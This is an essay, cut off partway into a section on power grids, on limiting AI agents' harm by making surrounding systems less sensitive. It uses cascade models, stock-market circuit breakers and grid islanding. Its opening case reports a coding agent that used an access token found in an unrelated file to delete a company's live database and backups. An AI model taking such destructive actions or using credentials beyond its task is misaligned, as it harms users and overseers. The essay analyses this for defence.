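# Limiting an AI system's impact by making the world less sensitive, instead of capping the agent's resources

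## How a small action can have a large effect, and two ways to limit it

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or sending requests to other software. People who want to limit the damage an agent can do mostly limit the agent itself, for instance by capping its budget or running time. The alternative is to change the systems around the agent so that a given action does less harm. Stock exchanges, grid operators and software maintainers worked on this long before AI agents existed, because of human error and human attackers.

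A case from April 2026 shows how few resources an agent needs to cause a large loss. On 24 April, an AI coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine job for PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental businesses. The agent was working in the staging environment, where changes are tried out away from live data. According to the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in a file unrelated to the job and used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. Within nine seconds, the command deleted the volume, which held both the live database and its backups.

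The next morning customers turned up at rental counters where the staff had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his clients rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with a machine-written summary, puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps off-site copies for disasters and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The lasting loss was therefore small, but one request that took almost no effort to send had caused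 considerable disruption.

### Capping the agent, or changing what its actions do

One response to a case like this is a *resource cap*, a limit on what the agent may consume, such as computation, money, time or number of actions. Enforcing it requires *metering*, or measuring the agent's consumption. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a fairly complete version. Its contract gives each resource its own budget, with sample values of 100,000 tokens (the chunks of text a language model reads and writes), 50 calls to outside software, ten rounds of iteration and $5 of outside spending. A monitor outside the agent adds up consumption after every action and stops the agent when any budget runs out, whether or not the agent cooperates.

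Caps of this sort solve a real problem. Ye and Tan open with a four-agent research system in which two agents got stuck asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days and cost $47,000. In their test on 70 programming problems, agents with a 50,000-token budget and at most three rounds used 90% fewer tokens than agents with no token limit and up to six rounds. The capped agents solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the harm in the runaway loop was the bill itself, so limiting consumption would have limited the harm. A cap of fifty calls would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which took only one.

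Railway customers who deleted a volume from the company's web dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API, the interface that other programs use, took effect at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour window for both. An agent can still send the same command just as easily, but it now has a much smaller effect. This is a *defender-side measure*, a change to the surrounding system, not the agent, that reduces the harm a given action can do.

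Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, make a similar distinction for policy in general. "Capability-modifying" interventions affect which AI systems people build and who can use them. "Adaptation" takes those systems and their users as given and reduces the resulting harm. They compare this to climate policy, where governments can both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that still happens. They propose adaptation as a complement to controls on AI systems, partly because those controls get harder to apply as more people become able to train capable models.

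Another line of research writes the limit into the agent's goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) subtracts from the agent's score a penalty that grows with the difference between the actual world and the world as it would be if nobody had ever switched the agent on. Both proposals work only if the agent pursues the objective its designers wrote. *Bounded impact*, as the term is used here, requires a guarantee that total harm stays below a stated level whatever the agent's goals. Neither paper offers such a guarantee, but both contain examples relevant to what a meter should measure.

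### Leverage points

A *leverage point* is a place in a system where a small action has a disproportionately large effect. The best-known treatment is *Leverage Points: Places to Intervene in a System* (1999), an essay by the systems scientist Donella Meadows. It ranks twelve kinds of leverage point, from weak ones, such as tax rates and other numbers, up to the system's goals and the beliefs behind them.

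Meadows was looking for places to improve a system. A defender has to use her list to find places to protect, because a place where a little effort does a lot of good will often be one where a little effort does a lot of damage. Some of her rankings carry over directly. She thought that slowing a self-reinforcing loop usually achieves more than strengthening the loops that push back against it, which is roughly the argument for stopping failures from spreading instead of getting better at cleaning up after them. She ranked buffers (spare stock, spare capacity) among the weaker places to intervene because they tend to be physical and hard to change. That seems less true of software, where Railway could add a 48-hour buffer within days. She also repeated a warning from her teacher Jay Forrester that people often find the right leverage point and then push it in the wrong direction, a mistake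 defenders can make too.

At PocketOS the leverage point combined a command that deleted live data immediately with a token authorized to issue it. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says he had no idea it could do anything else. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens with narrower powers. He concedes, however, that the steps for creating one didn't make it obvious which kind to pick, and that the easiest route gave a token more access than the work required. Either way, nobody at PocketOS knew the leverage point was there, which is probably normal.

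### Why a cap needs a bound on gain

To make the weakness of a cap precise, suppose an action costs the agent *c* and does harm *h*, both measured in dollars for simplicity. The action's *gain* is h/c, the harm per dollar spent. The *worst-case gain*, G, is the highest gain among all the actions open to the agent. Now suppose the agent has a resource cap R. However many actions it takes, each does harm of at most G times its cost, and the costs total at most R, so the total harm is at most G × R.

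Two repairs are necessary. The ratio h/c becomes useless for actions that cost almost nothing, so it is better to set those aside and write B for the most harm that the agent could do with all of them together. The bound is then

**total harm ≤ B + G × R**

The argument also assumes that the total harm from several actions is the sum of their individual harms, which is false when two harmless steps are disastrous in combination. Counting any such combination as a single action, with a single harm and a single gain, fixes this.

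An invented example shows why the worst case matters more than the average. Say an agent has $5 to spend, most of the actions open to it do $1 of harm per dollar, and one in ten thousand does $1 million of harm per dollar. An agent that picks actions at random does about $101 of harm per dollar on average, or roughly $500 with its whole budget. An agent that goes looking for the rare action can do $5 million. Halving the cap brings that down to $2.5 million. Removing the one rare action brings it down to $5. (If there is another action almost as bad, of course, removing the first one achieves very little, since G just drops to the next-highest value.)

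R is the part of the formula that engineers can control fairly well, though not perfectly. Ye and Tan note that a program learns how many tokens a model call used only after the call ends, so their monitor can block the next call but can't stop the current one. In one of their trials, an agent with a 40,000-token budget had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) tightens control by computing a token quote before each call and enforcing the limit through trusted infrastructure, without relying on the agent's own usage reports. These methods make R more exact but don't change G or B.

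Without a known ceiling on G, the cap guarantees nothing. G is presumably finite because the total possible harm is finite, but a limit that high isn't a useful safety guarantee. Lowering R doesn't help much, because the product of G and R remains unknown for any cap above zero, and B doesn't shrink with R. Defining R as the number of actions might remove B, but G would then be the harm from the worst single action, and a single action caused the damage at PocketOS.

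Instead of measuring the resources an agent uses, one could measure its influence on the world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* considers one such measure, empowerment, which measures in bits how precisely an agent's actions determine what happens around it. The paper's counterexample is a button that cuts the power to a million houses. Pressing it or not is a single yes-or-no choice, so the button counts as only one bit of empowerment. But an agent has maximum empowerment if someone nearby writes down everything it does, even if it has hardly any effect on the world. Tokens have the same defect as bits, since neither has a fixed relation to harm.

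Some engineers already keep the two separate. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes three budgets: one for an agent's money and computation, one for the attention of human reviewers, and one for risk. The risk budget covers the impact of a failure, whether anyone can reverse it, and its "blast radius", meaning how much else fails as a result. This is a sensible way to organise the work, but filling in the risk budget requires estimating how bad each action could be, which is most of what estimating G requires.

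The worst case may not need to include every action that has a large effect. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The AI serves apricots instead of biscuits, partly as a result the voter chooses Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by that vote. The breakfast has an enormous gain, but they argue that it shouldn't count as high impact, because any number of trivial things could have swung an election that close and nobody could have predicted which. They want to measure effects that someone could foresee.

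For an agent that is trying to do harm this seems right, because it can only exploit leverage points that it can identify. One drawback is that G then depends on what the agent knows, so it can rise as agents get more capable even if the world stays the same. An agent can also hit a high-gain action by accident, without looking for one. The PocketOS agent may have done this. It wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, though a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. For accidents, the relevant number is closer to an average, weighted by how often agents take each action by accident, and a cap does help because fewer actions mean fewer chances for an accident. A cap also limits how long a hostile agent can spend searching. That is probably the best argument for metering, though it is not a guarantee.

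### A simple model of cascades

G can be very large because one failure can cause others, which cause more in turn. This chain is called a *cascade*, and its simplest model is the branching process, which mathematicians first developed to describe how populations grow or die out.

Start with one failure. Suppose each failure causes *k* others on average. The first failure then leads to k failures in the second generation, k² in the third and so on, for an expected total of

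**1 + k + k² + k³ + …**

If k is below 1, the terms shrink and the sum is 1/(1 − k). The expected total is 20 failures when k = 0.95, 5 when k = 0.8, and 2 when k = 0.5.

Lowering k helps most when k is close to 1. Going from 0.95 to 0.9 halves the expected total, from 20 failures to 10, while the same reduction starting from 0.5 reduces the total by about a fifth of one failure. If k instead drifts up from 0.95 to 0.99, the expected total rises from 20 to 100. A defender who measures k at slightly below 1 shouldn't feel very safe, since a small error in the measurement causes a large error in the expected total.

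When k is above 1, the terms grow. With k = 1.5, the expected total has no bound in a system of unlimited size. But if something stops the cascade after five generations, counting the first failure as one, the expected total is 1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375 + 5.0625, or about 13. That is fewer failures than the system with k = 0.95 has on average when nobody intervenes.

Power engineers use this model on real blackouts. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) defines the same parameter as the average number of "child" outages per "parent" outage, and assumes it is below 1 for blackouts, so every cascade eventually dies out. The model leaves out the physics of the grid, but engineers can estimate its few parameters from a fairly small set of records and then predict how many outages to expect in total.

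The same paper covers failures of several kinds that can cause one another. It replaces k with a matrix of averages, with one entry for each combination of parent and child kinds, and the matrix's largest eigenvalue determines whether cascades die out. Suppose there are two systems, and each failure causes an average of 0.5 more failures in its own system. Cascades in either system alone would tend to die out. If the systems are then connected so that each failure also causes an average of 0.6 failures in the other system, each failure causes 1.1 others in total and the cascade tends to grow, although inspecting either system separately would reveal no problem.

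The average size of a cascade can mislead. Suppose the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counting independent rare events. At k = 0.95 the expected total is 20 failures, but about 39% of cascades stop at the first. The standard deviation is about 87, more than four times the mean, because the average comes mostly from a few very large cascades. At k = 0.5 the mean and the standard deviation are both 2. An operator could see a dozen incidents end while still small and conclude that the system is robust, when it is just below the threshold.

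*Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) works out how cascade sizes vary on either side of the threshold in systems of 100,000 and 200,000 components. When each failure causes an average (k) of one further failure or less, the sizes follow a power law with a cutoff, so small cascades are common, larger ones are steadily rarer, and those beyond a certain size almost never happen. When k is above one, the sizes fall into two clusters. Under the Poisson assumption with k = 1.5, about 42% of cascades die out early and the rest continue until they start to run out of components. The paper also discusses a conjecture that power grids drive themselves towards the threshold, though it says nobody clearly knows how this would happen. If the conjecture is right, a one-off reduction in k may not last.

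The model has another weakness that matters a lot for AI agents. It uses a single k for the whole system, and estimates of k come mainly from records of accidental faults. An attacker can start a cascade where failures spread most easily, or start several at once. An estimate based on accidental faults will then be too low, just as average gain understates worst-case gain.

### Four kinds of defence

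A slightly fuller version of the model shows where a defender can act. Let *q* be the chance that anyone finds the trigger, *p* the chance that the trigger works when someone tries it, *h* the harm from each failure, and *n* the number of generations before something stops the cascade. Then

**expected harm = q × p × h × (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹)**

and the harm can never exceed h × N, where N is the number of components that the cascade can reach. Each of the four kinds of defence works on a different part of this.

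| Defence | What it does | What it lowers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting | Ends the chain early | n | Trading halt: an automatic stop to trading when prices move past a set threshold |
| Separating | Limits how far the chain can reach | N | Islanding: splitting a power grid into parts so that a disturbance in one does not spread |
| Hardening | Makes triggers fail, or makes each failure cause fewer others | p or k | Repairing flaws in widely used software |
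| Withholding knowledge | Makes it less likely that anyone finds the trigger | q | Staged access: releasing hazardous knowledge to vetted users first, or only to them |

All four appear in the PocketOS case. The 48-hour delay on deletions is a form of halting, because it puts a stop between the command and the loss. Tokens limited to one project separate that project from the rest of the account, and Crane's demand that backups be stored outside the volume they back up also calls for separation. He also wanted a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, which would be hardening, because the same command would usually fail. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a Railway service that issues short-lived tokens and leaves none on disk. That comes close to withholding knowledge, because an agent searching through files would find no token.

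Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptation by where it interrupts the path from an AI system's use to its eventual impact. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or more expensive, *defence* keeps the use from causing its first harm, and *remedy* limits what follows from that harm. Withholding knowledge mostly falls under avoidance and hardening mostly under defence, while halting and separating usually begin after something has gone wrong. The match isn't exact, because Bernardi and colleagues count the staged release of an AI model as a control on the technology rather than as adaptation, whereas a lab that keeps a list of unpatched software flaws private would be practising avoidance. Also, remedies such as compensation, or the off-site copies that rescued PocketOS, don't shorten the chain but lower h, the harm that each failure eventually does.

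The four kinds also differ in what they can guarantee. Hardening and withholding knowledge only make large cascades less likely. With k at 0.5, the expected cascade is tiny, but the model still allows a very unlikely one that takes down everything within reach. Separating limits how large a cascade can get, as long as the separation holds. If a network of 10,000 components is split into ten equal parts with no links between them, a single trigger can bring down at most 1,000. Bounding impact in the strict sense requires such a limit. It matters less to someone who only wants fewer disasters like the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

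Halting lies somewhere in between. The figure of 13 failures at k = 1.5 is only an average, and it assumes that something notices the cascade and stops it by the fifth generation. The time available to do that depends on how fast the generations follow one another. When a deletion takes nine seconds, no person will step in, so the halt has to be automatic, and somebody has to decide in advance what triggers it.

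## Trading halts in financial markets

Since 1988, American stock exchanges have had to set in advance what triggers an automatic trading halt, and they have revised these triggers several times. They adopted the first rules in response to the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6%. Kodres's *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* describes the original idea as a time-out that might stop prices from overshooting but that nobody expected to change their direction.

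### How selling feeds on itself

A falling price can cause more selling. Investors who borrowed to buy shares have to put up more cash as the shares fall, and their brokers sell the shares if they can't. A stop-loss order is a standing instruction to sell once the price drops to a chosen level. Some strategies require investors to sell more as prices fall. Kodres's example is portfolio insurance, popular in 1987, whose users protected their shares by selling index futures (contracts that gain or lose with the whole market) and had to sell more of them the further the market fell. The commission that investigated the 1987 crash thought this selling had sped up the crash, though later studies have questioned how much. The buyers who would normally absorb the sales may also withdraw their orders, so each sale moves the price more.

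Much of this happened within half an hour on 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash. According to the official account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. New York time to offset possible losses on shares it already owned. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

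On a quiet day, the 9% rule would have kept the sale slow. But the selling itself raised trading volume, and the program responded by selling faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identifies this loop as central to the official findings. The program's own trading helped raise its rate limit, and the same problem is likely whenever an agent's limit is set relative to the activity around it.

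High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, absorbed some of the first sales. So did arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis cheaply and sold the matching shares, spreading the fall to the stock market. Kirilenko and colleagues used account-level records of every E-mini trade and found that the high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the previous three days. These firms could absorb little of the fund's sale. They and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000.

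By 2:45:28 fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, under 1% of the level that morning. The regulators' report found that many firms' trading systems had paused automatically when prices moved past preset limits, so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together the pauses took buyers out of the market just when they were needed.

At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, stopped trading in it for five seconds. Its software does this automatically when a run of stop-loss orders would push the price more than six index points, then roughly half a percent. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction then set the price at which trading resumed. The E-mini stabilised and began to recover. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51 while the market rose, according to FOW's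 *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so the cascade stopped even though its trigger was still active. The timing strongly suggests that the pause was responsible, though one episode can't prove it.

Individual shares had no such pause. CME Group's own account of the day records a sale of shares in the consulting firm Accenture for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. The Dow fell about 9%, which did not trigger the market-wide halt because the rules then required a 10% fall.

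### The American rules

Regulators lowered the thresholds after the flash crash. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from six trading and investment firms, details the rules in force in March 2020. Each morning, the operator of the shared price feed calculates three levels from the previous day's S&P 500 close. From 9:30 it checks the index once a second.

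- A fall of 7% stops trading in all US shares and share options for 15 minutes.
- A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes.
- A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day.

The first two halts can each happen only once a day, and not at all from 3:25 p.m. onwards.

When the index crosses a threshold, the feed sends a message, the exchange that lists each stock halts it, and the other trading venues follow. In March 2020 this process halted trading in more than 9,000 securities and about 900,000 options series. The halts spread quickly but not instantly. Connault (2020), in *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)*, found a trade of 100 eBay shares on a second exchange more than 60 milliseconds after the listing exchange had halted the stock.

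During a halt, traders can generally still enter, change and cancel orders, though the details vary by exchange. Because exchanges don't match these orders, buyers' bids can exceed sellers' asking prices. Shortly before trading resumed on 9 March, one buyer was offering $205 for a share of QQQ, a fund that tracks large Nasdaq companies, while a seller was asking $187. An auction resolves such mismatches by pooling the orders and trading as many shares as possible at a single price. Every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

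Connault points out that a computer doesn't need 15 minutes to run an auction, so the length must be for people's benefit. He saw groups of orders disappear all at once while nothing else was happening, possibly because a person had intervened, but he thought only traders could say whether the time was useful. Kodres gives another reason for halts, which may matter more. A halt lets the clearing house, which guarantees futures trades, check that its members can pay and collect more money from them if necessary.

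Individual stocks have their own rules, known as limit up-limit down. Each stock may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. The band is usually 5% either way for the largest companies and 10% for others. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the listing exchange pauses trading in the stock for five minutes. Because the band moves with the price, it limits how fast the price can fall, but not how far. A stock could lose half its value in a day without a pause if it fell gradually. The market-wide thresholds are fixed to the previous day's close, so they depend on the total fall, however gradual.

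### The four halts of March 2020

As the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold four times in eight trading days. It never reached 13%.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' international trade body, examined high-frequency trade and quote data for companies just inside and just outside the S&P 500. According to the federation's press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, returns on average stabilised after the halts, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Traders also tended to hold back from aggressive orders just before a halt, rather than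 rushing to sell. However, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a pause in one stock.

Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change around an event with the change in a comparison group. They found that volatility rose immediately after reopening and that the spread between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen hardest. They conclude that the halts helped stabilise the market despite making conditions worse at first.

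These results are compatible if the disturbance was brief. The MWCB Working Group's charts also suggest that it was, since volatility was high at the open and subsided soon after trading resumed. How far it subsided is less clear, because the body of the group's report differs from its conclusion. According to the body, volatility in ordinary shares returned to the level typical of that turbulent spring, and only exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like a stock) came close to the calm of January. The conclusion says volatility returned to January levels, without distinguishing between the two. Summaries of the World Federation of Exchanges paper also differ. Investment Executive reports wider spreads after the halts, while ASX's *An Australian perspective on circuit breakers and market quality* reports lower trading costs.

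None of this shows what would have happened without the halts. They stopped trading in every US stock at once, which left no US stocks for comparison, and volatility tends to fall after a spike anyway. The two most favourable accounts also come from organisations that run exchanges or trade on them.

Pauses in single stocks allow a cleaner comparison because other stocks keep trading. Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, applied a difference-in-differences design to Nasdaq's order records. Pauses tended to break short-term price trends and helped the market find a price, but they increased volatility and spreads afterward. Moise (2023) studied the price bands during the COVID-19 crisis and found that they interfered with trading and split it between venues when markets were under stress. A pause seems to give traders time to work out the right price, but they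 face worse trading conditions when they return.

### The magnet effect

A halt could also cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins, and their sales push the price to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the cascade model, a halt reduces the number of generations, but the prospect of one may raise k, the number of further sales each sale causes.

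Investors can rush to sell before a halt without panicking. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing model a market with two groups of investors, optimists and pessimists. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. While the market is open, they can sell a little whenever prices fall, so they never owe more than they own. They can't sell during a halt, so bad news then could ruin anyone still in debt. The optimists therefore have to pay off all their borrowing before the halt begins, and only the pessimists can buy their shares. The price at the threshold that triggers the halt then reflects the pessimists' opinion alone, even if they own only a small part of the market's wealth. Because everyone can foresee this, prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold and are more likely to hit it.

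In the basic version of the model, a halt lasts for the rest of the day, so it resembles the rule China introduced on 1 January 2016 more than America's 15-minute pauses. Under China's rule, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market until the next day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m., and it reached 7% less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it had fallen 5% by 9:42 a.m. and 7% by 9:58, about a minute after reopening. Regulators suspended the rule from the following day, after four trading days in which the market had lost more than 10%.

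Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, tested for a magnet effect using second-by-second data on Chinese index futures. As the index approached a halt threshold, prices became no more likely to fall and ordinary volatility stayed about the same, but sudden price jumps became significantly more likely. Demand for immediate trades rose, while the supply of orders to meet it did not. In an earlier period without the rule, the index also fell far enough to have triggered a halt, but its distance from the would-be threshold had no significant effect on jumps.

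That comparison is good evidence, though it covers very few episodes. Jian and colleagues also say that there was no major economic shock or news during the four days, but this is debatable because the yuan was weakening and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January.

Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, describe the empirical results across the wider literature as inconsistent. Most of these results concern single stocks or futures, because market-wide halts are rare. Magnani and Munro (2018), in *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, ran a laboratory market in which participants feared a future need for cash and received news over time. When the news was of poor quality, halts could make trading behaviour worse, which suggests that a halt helps only if people learn something during it.

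Three of the American halts in 2020 provide little evidence about the magnet effect. On 9 March, SPY, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500, fell past −7% at about 9:10, twenty minutes before the market opened. The official index didn't reach −7% until 9:34 because it used the previous day's closing price for any stock that hadn't yet traded. Kodres, writing in 2020, saw prices accelerating towards the threshold and judged that the magnet effect was occurring. On 9 March, at least, much of that acceleration came from old prices dropping out of the calculation. The index approached the threshold gradually during normal trading only on 18 March.

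The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect either. It noted that the index came within a percentage point of the threshold on 11 March before turning back, and that on the other days it kept falling after the halt without stopping at any particular level. But the continued falls don't show whether traders rushed to sell before the halts.

### Why China's halts failed and America's didn't

On 27 October 1997, the United States had an episode that looked more like China's. Under an older rule, trading halted after the market fell 4.5%, then halted again soon after it resumed.

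| | US, October 1997 | China, January 2016 | US, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First halt | −4.5%, 30 minutes | ±5%, 15 minutes | −7%, 15 minutes |
| Second threshold | About −7%, closed for the day | ±7%, closed for the day | −13%, 15 minutes |
| Time from reopening to second halt | 24 minutes | Under 7 minutes, then about 1 minute | Never reached |

The gap between the thresholds looks like the most important difference. After the first halt in China, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who might need cash had a strong reason to sell at once. After an American halt in 2020, the next threshold was six points away, and crossing it would have stopped trading for only another 15 minutes. According to the MWCB Working Group, many people in the industry thought that the low thresholds, the short distance between them and the prospect of closing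 for the day might all have added to the selling in 1997. Jian and colleagues also cite a study by Goldstein and Kavajecz that found signs of a magnet effect in New York that October.

The first threshold also has to be one that the market rarely reaches. If an ordinary bad day can trigger a halt, traders will regularly have reason to rush to trade before the halt. The S&P 500 had fallen 7% within a day only 16 times since 1962, including the four in March 2020. The CSI 300 had lost 45% between June and August 2015, so a 5% move was hardly an emergency.

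Other explanations remain possible. American traders had decades to get used to the system, and the exchanges test it four times a year. The Federal Reserve was cutting interest rates and lending on a large scale in March 2020. Chinese exchanges also had daily 10% limits on single stocks, so their investors had reason to worry about being unable to sell. Three episodes are too few to separate these factors, but the resemblance between New York in 1997 and Shanghai in 2016 suggests that the design of the rule matters more than the country.

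### Halts that don't reach every venue

Traders who can't sell in one place will sell in another if they can. Kodres notes that the commission on the 1987 crash understood this and wanted trading in shares and futures to stop together. In May 2010, individual stocks kept falling while futures trading was paused. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) covers the regulators' preliminary report, which raised the possibility that this mismatch had made things worse.

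In March 2020, CME staff still had to stop futures trading by hand when the stock exchanges halted. CME doesn't receive the exchanges' automatic message, so its staff acted after hearing the announcement on a conference line. That took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts traded.

On 24 August 2015, some exchange-traded funds fell much further than the shares they held. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, many shares opened late or hit their price bands, so traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth or offset the risk of buying them, and many stopped trying. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, counted 1,278 pauses in 471 funds and stocks that day, although the S&P 500 didn't fall far enough for a market-wide halt. Each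 pause did what its rule required, but together the pauses disrupted the trading that normally keeps fund and share prices consistent.

Cryptocurrency markets have no common trading halt. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs on China, exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of positions that customers had taken with borrowed money, according to the data firm CoinGlass. On Binance, the largest exchange, a token called USDe, designed to be worth a dollar, briefly traded at around 65 cents while staying near a dollar elsewhere. Binance was valuing customers' collateral at its own prices, so the drop forced more sales. A halt on Binance alone might have stopped this cycle of forced sales, but it would also have left its customers unable to trade there while the rest of the market kept falling. Each exchange therefore has a reason not to halt first.

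### Setting off a halt on purpose

Once the S&P 500 has fallen 6.9%, a fairly small sale can stop trading in 9,000 securities. Someone might exploit this to trap competitors in their positions, or just to cause alarm. They could achieve much less under the American rule than under China's former 7% rule, because an American halt at 7% lasts 15 minutes and can't happen again that day.

The MWCB Working Group also insisted that the trigger be an index instead of a traded product, because a burst of orders can briefly distort the price of a single product. On 21 December 2020, SPY jumped from about $365 to $378.46 and fell back to $367.50 in less than a second. If SPY had been the trigger, a move about twice as large in the other direction would have stopped the whole market. To move the index, an attacker would have to move the share prices of a large part of its 500 companies at once, or else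 attack the calculation. S&P Dow Jones Indices runs the calculation in three data centres, but the group still called it a single point of failure because no independent organisation had a backup. The company said it intended to set one up.

Moving prices can also cost very little. Shortly before the flash crash, a trader named Navinder Singh Sarao placed thousands of E-mini orders that he planned to cancel, to give a false impression of selling pressure. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the orders were worth about $200 million, and he replaced or modified them 19,000 times. Economists disagree about how much they contributed to the crash, and Sarao wasn't trying to cause a halt. But orders that never result in a trade cost hardly anything, so a cap on an agent's spending wouldn't prevent them.

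### Checking orders before they reach the exchange

Markets also have a control on the agent's side. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest stock-trading firms in the US, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied new software to seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated an old function that didn't track which customer requests it had filled, so it kept sending orders to the market. From 212 customer orders, it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares by mistake.

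Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected these positions. The limit was not connected to the system that sent out orders, so the account exceeded it by a factor of more than 3,000. An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, already required any broker with direct access to an exchange to check orders automatically before sending them. The checks must block orders that would put a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

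A market-wide halt would not have been triggered, because the S&P 500 barely moved that day. Even today's price bands would probably have missed much of the trading. Knight's orders contributed to price moves of more than 5% in only 75 of the 154 stocks, and pausing one stock doesn't stop a faulty server from trading the others. A working pre-trade limit would have stopped the server almost immediately, because it is based on the firm's position and doesn't depend on a price move.

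A trading halt suited the flash crash of May 2010 better than a check on each order would have. The fund could afford its sale and owned the shares it was protecting, so a check would have found nothing wrong. The market access rule wouldn't have applied anyway, because it covers securities and the E-mini is a future. In March 2020, too, many investors could each have stayed within their own limits while the market fell 12%. A broker's check covers only the orders that pass through that broker, while a market-wide halt responds to everyone's trading together, though only after prices have fallen. A limit that shuts a firm down completely also stops its buying as well as its selling, as happened when firms paused their own trading in May 2010.

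## Splitting the power grid to stop a blackout

Power grids also depend on automatic devices that each protect one piece of equipment but can together bring down the whole grid. A protective relay measures the current, voltage or frequency at one point and disconnects a line, transformer or generator within a fraction of a second if the reading passes a preset limit. This protects equipment that can take months to replace. But each disconnection changes conditions on the rest of the grid, which may trigger other relays.

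EPRG (2024), an energy research group at Cambridge, lists seven blackouts between August and October 2003 that affected 112 million people. None of the grids was under stress or short of power stations beforehand. The Italian blackout, which covered the whole country except Sardinia, began when a line failed in Switzerland at three in the morning. Engineers can't prevent every fault, so they try to stop faults from spreading, most drastically by splitting the grid into islands.

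### How a grid failure spreads

A failure can spread through overloaded lines, falling frequency or loss of voltage control, and large blackouts often involve more than one of these.

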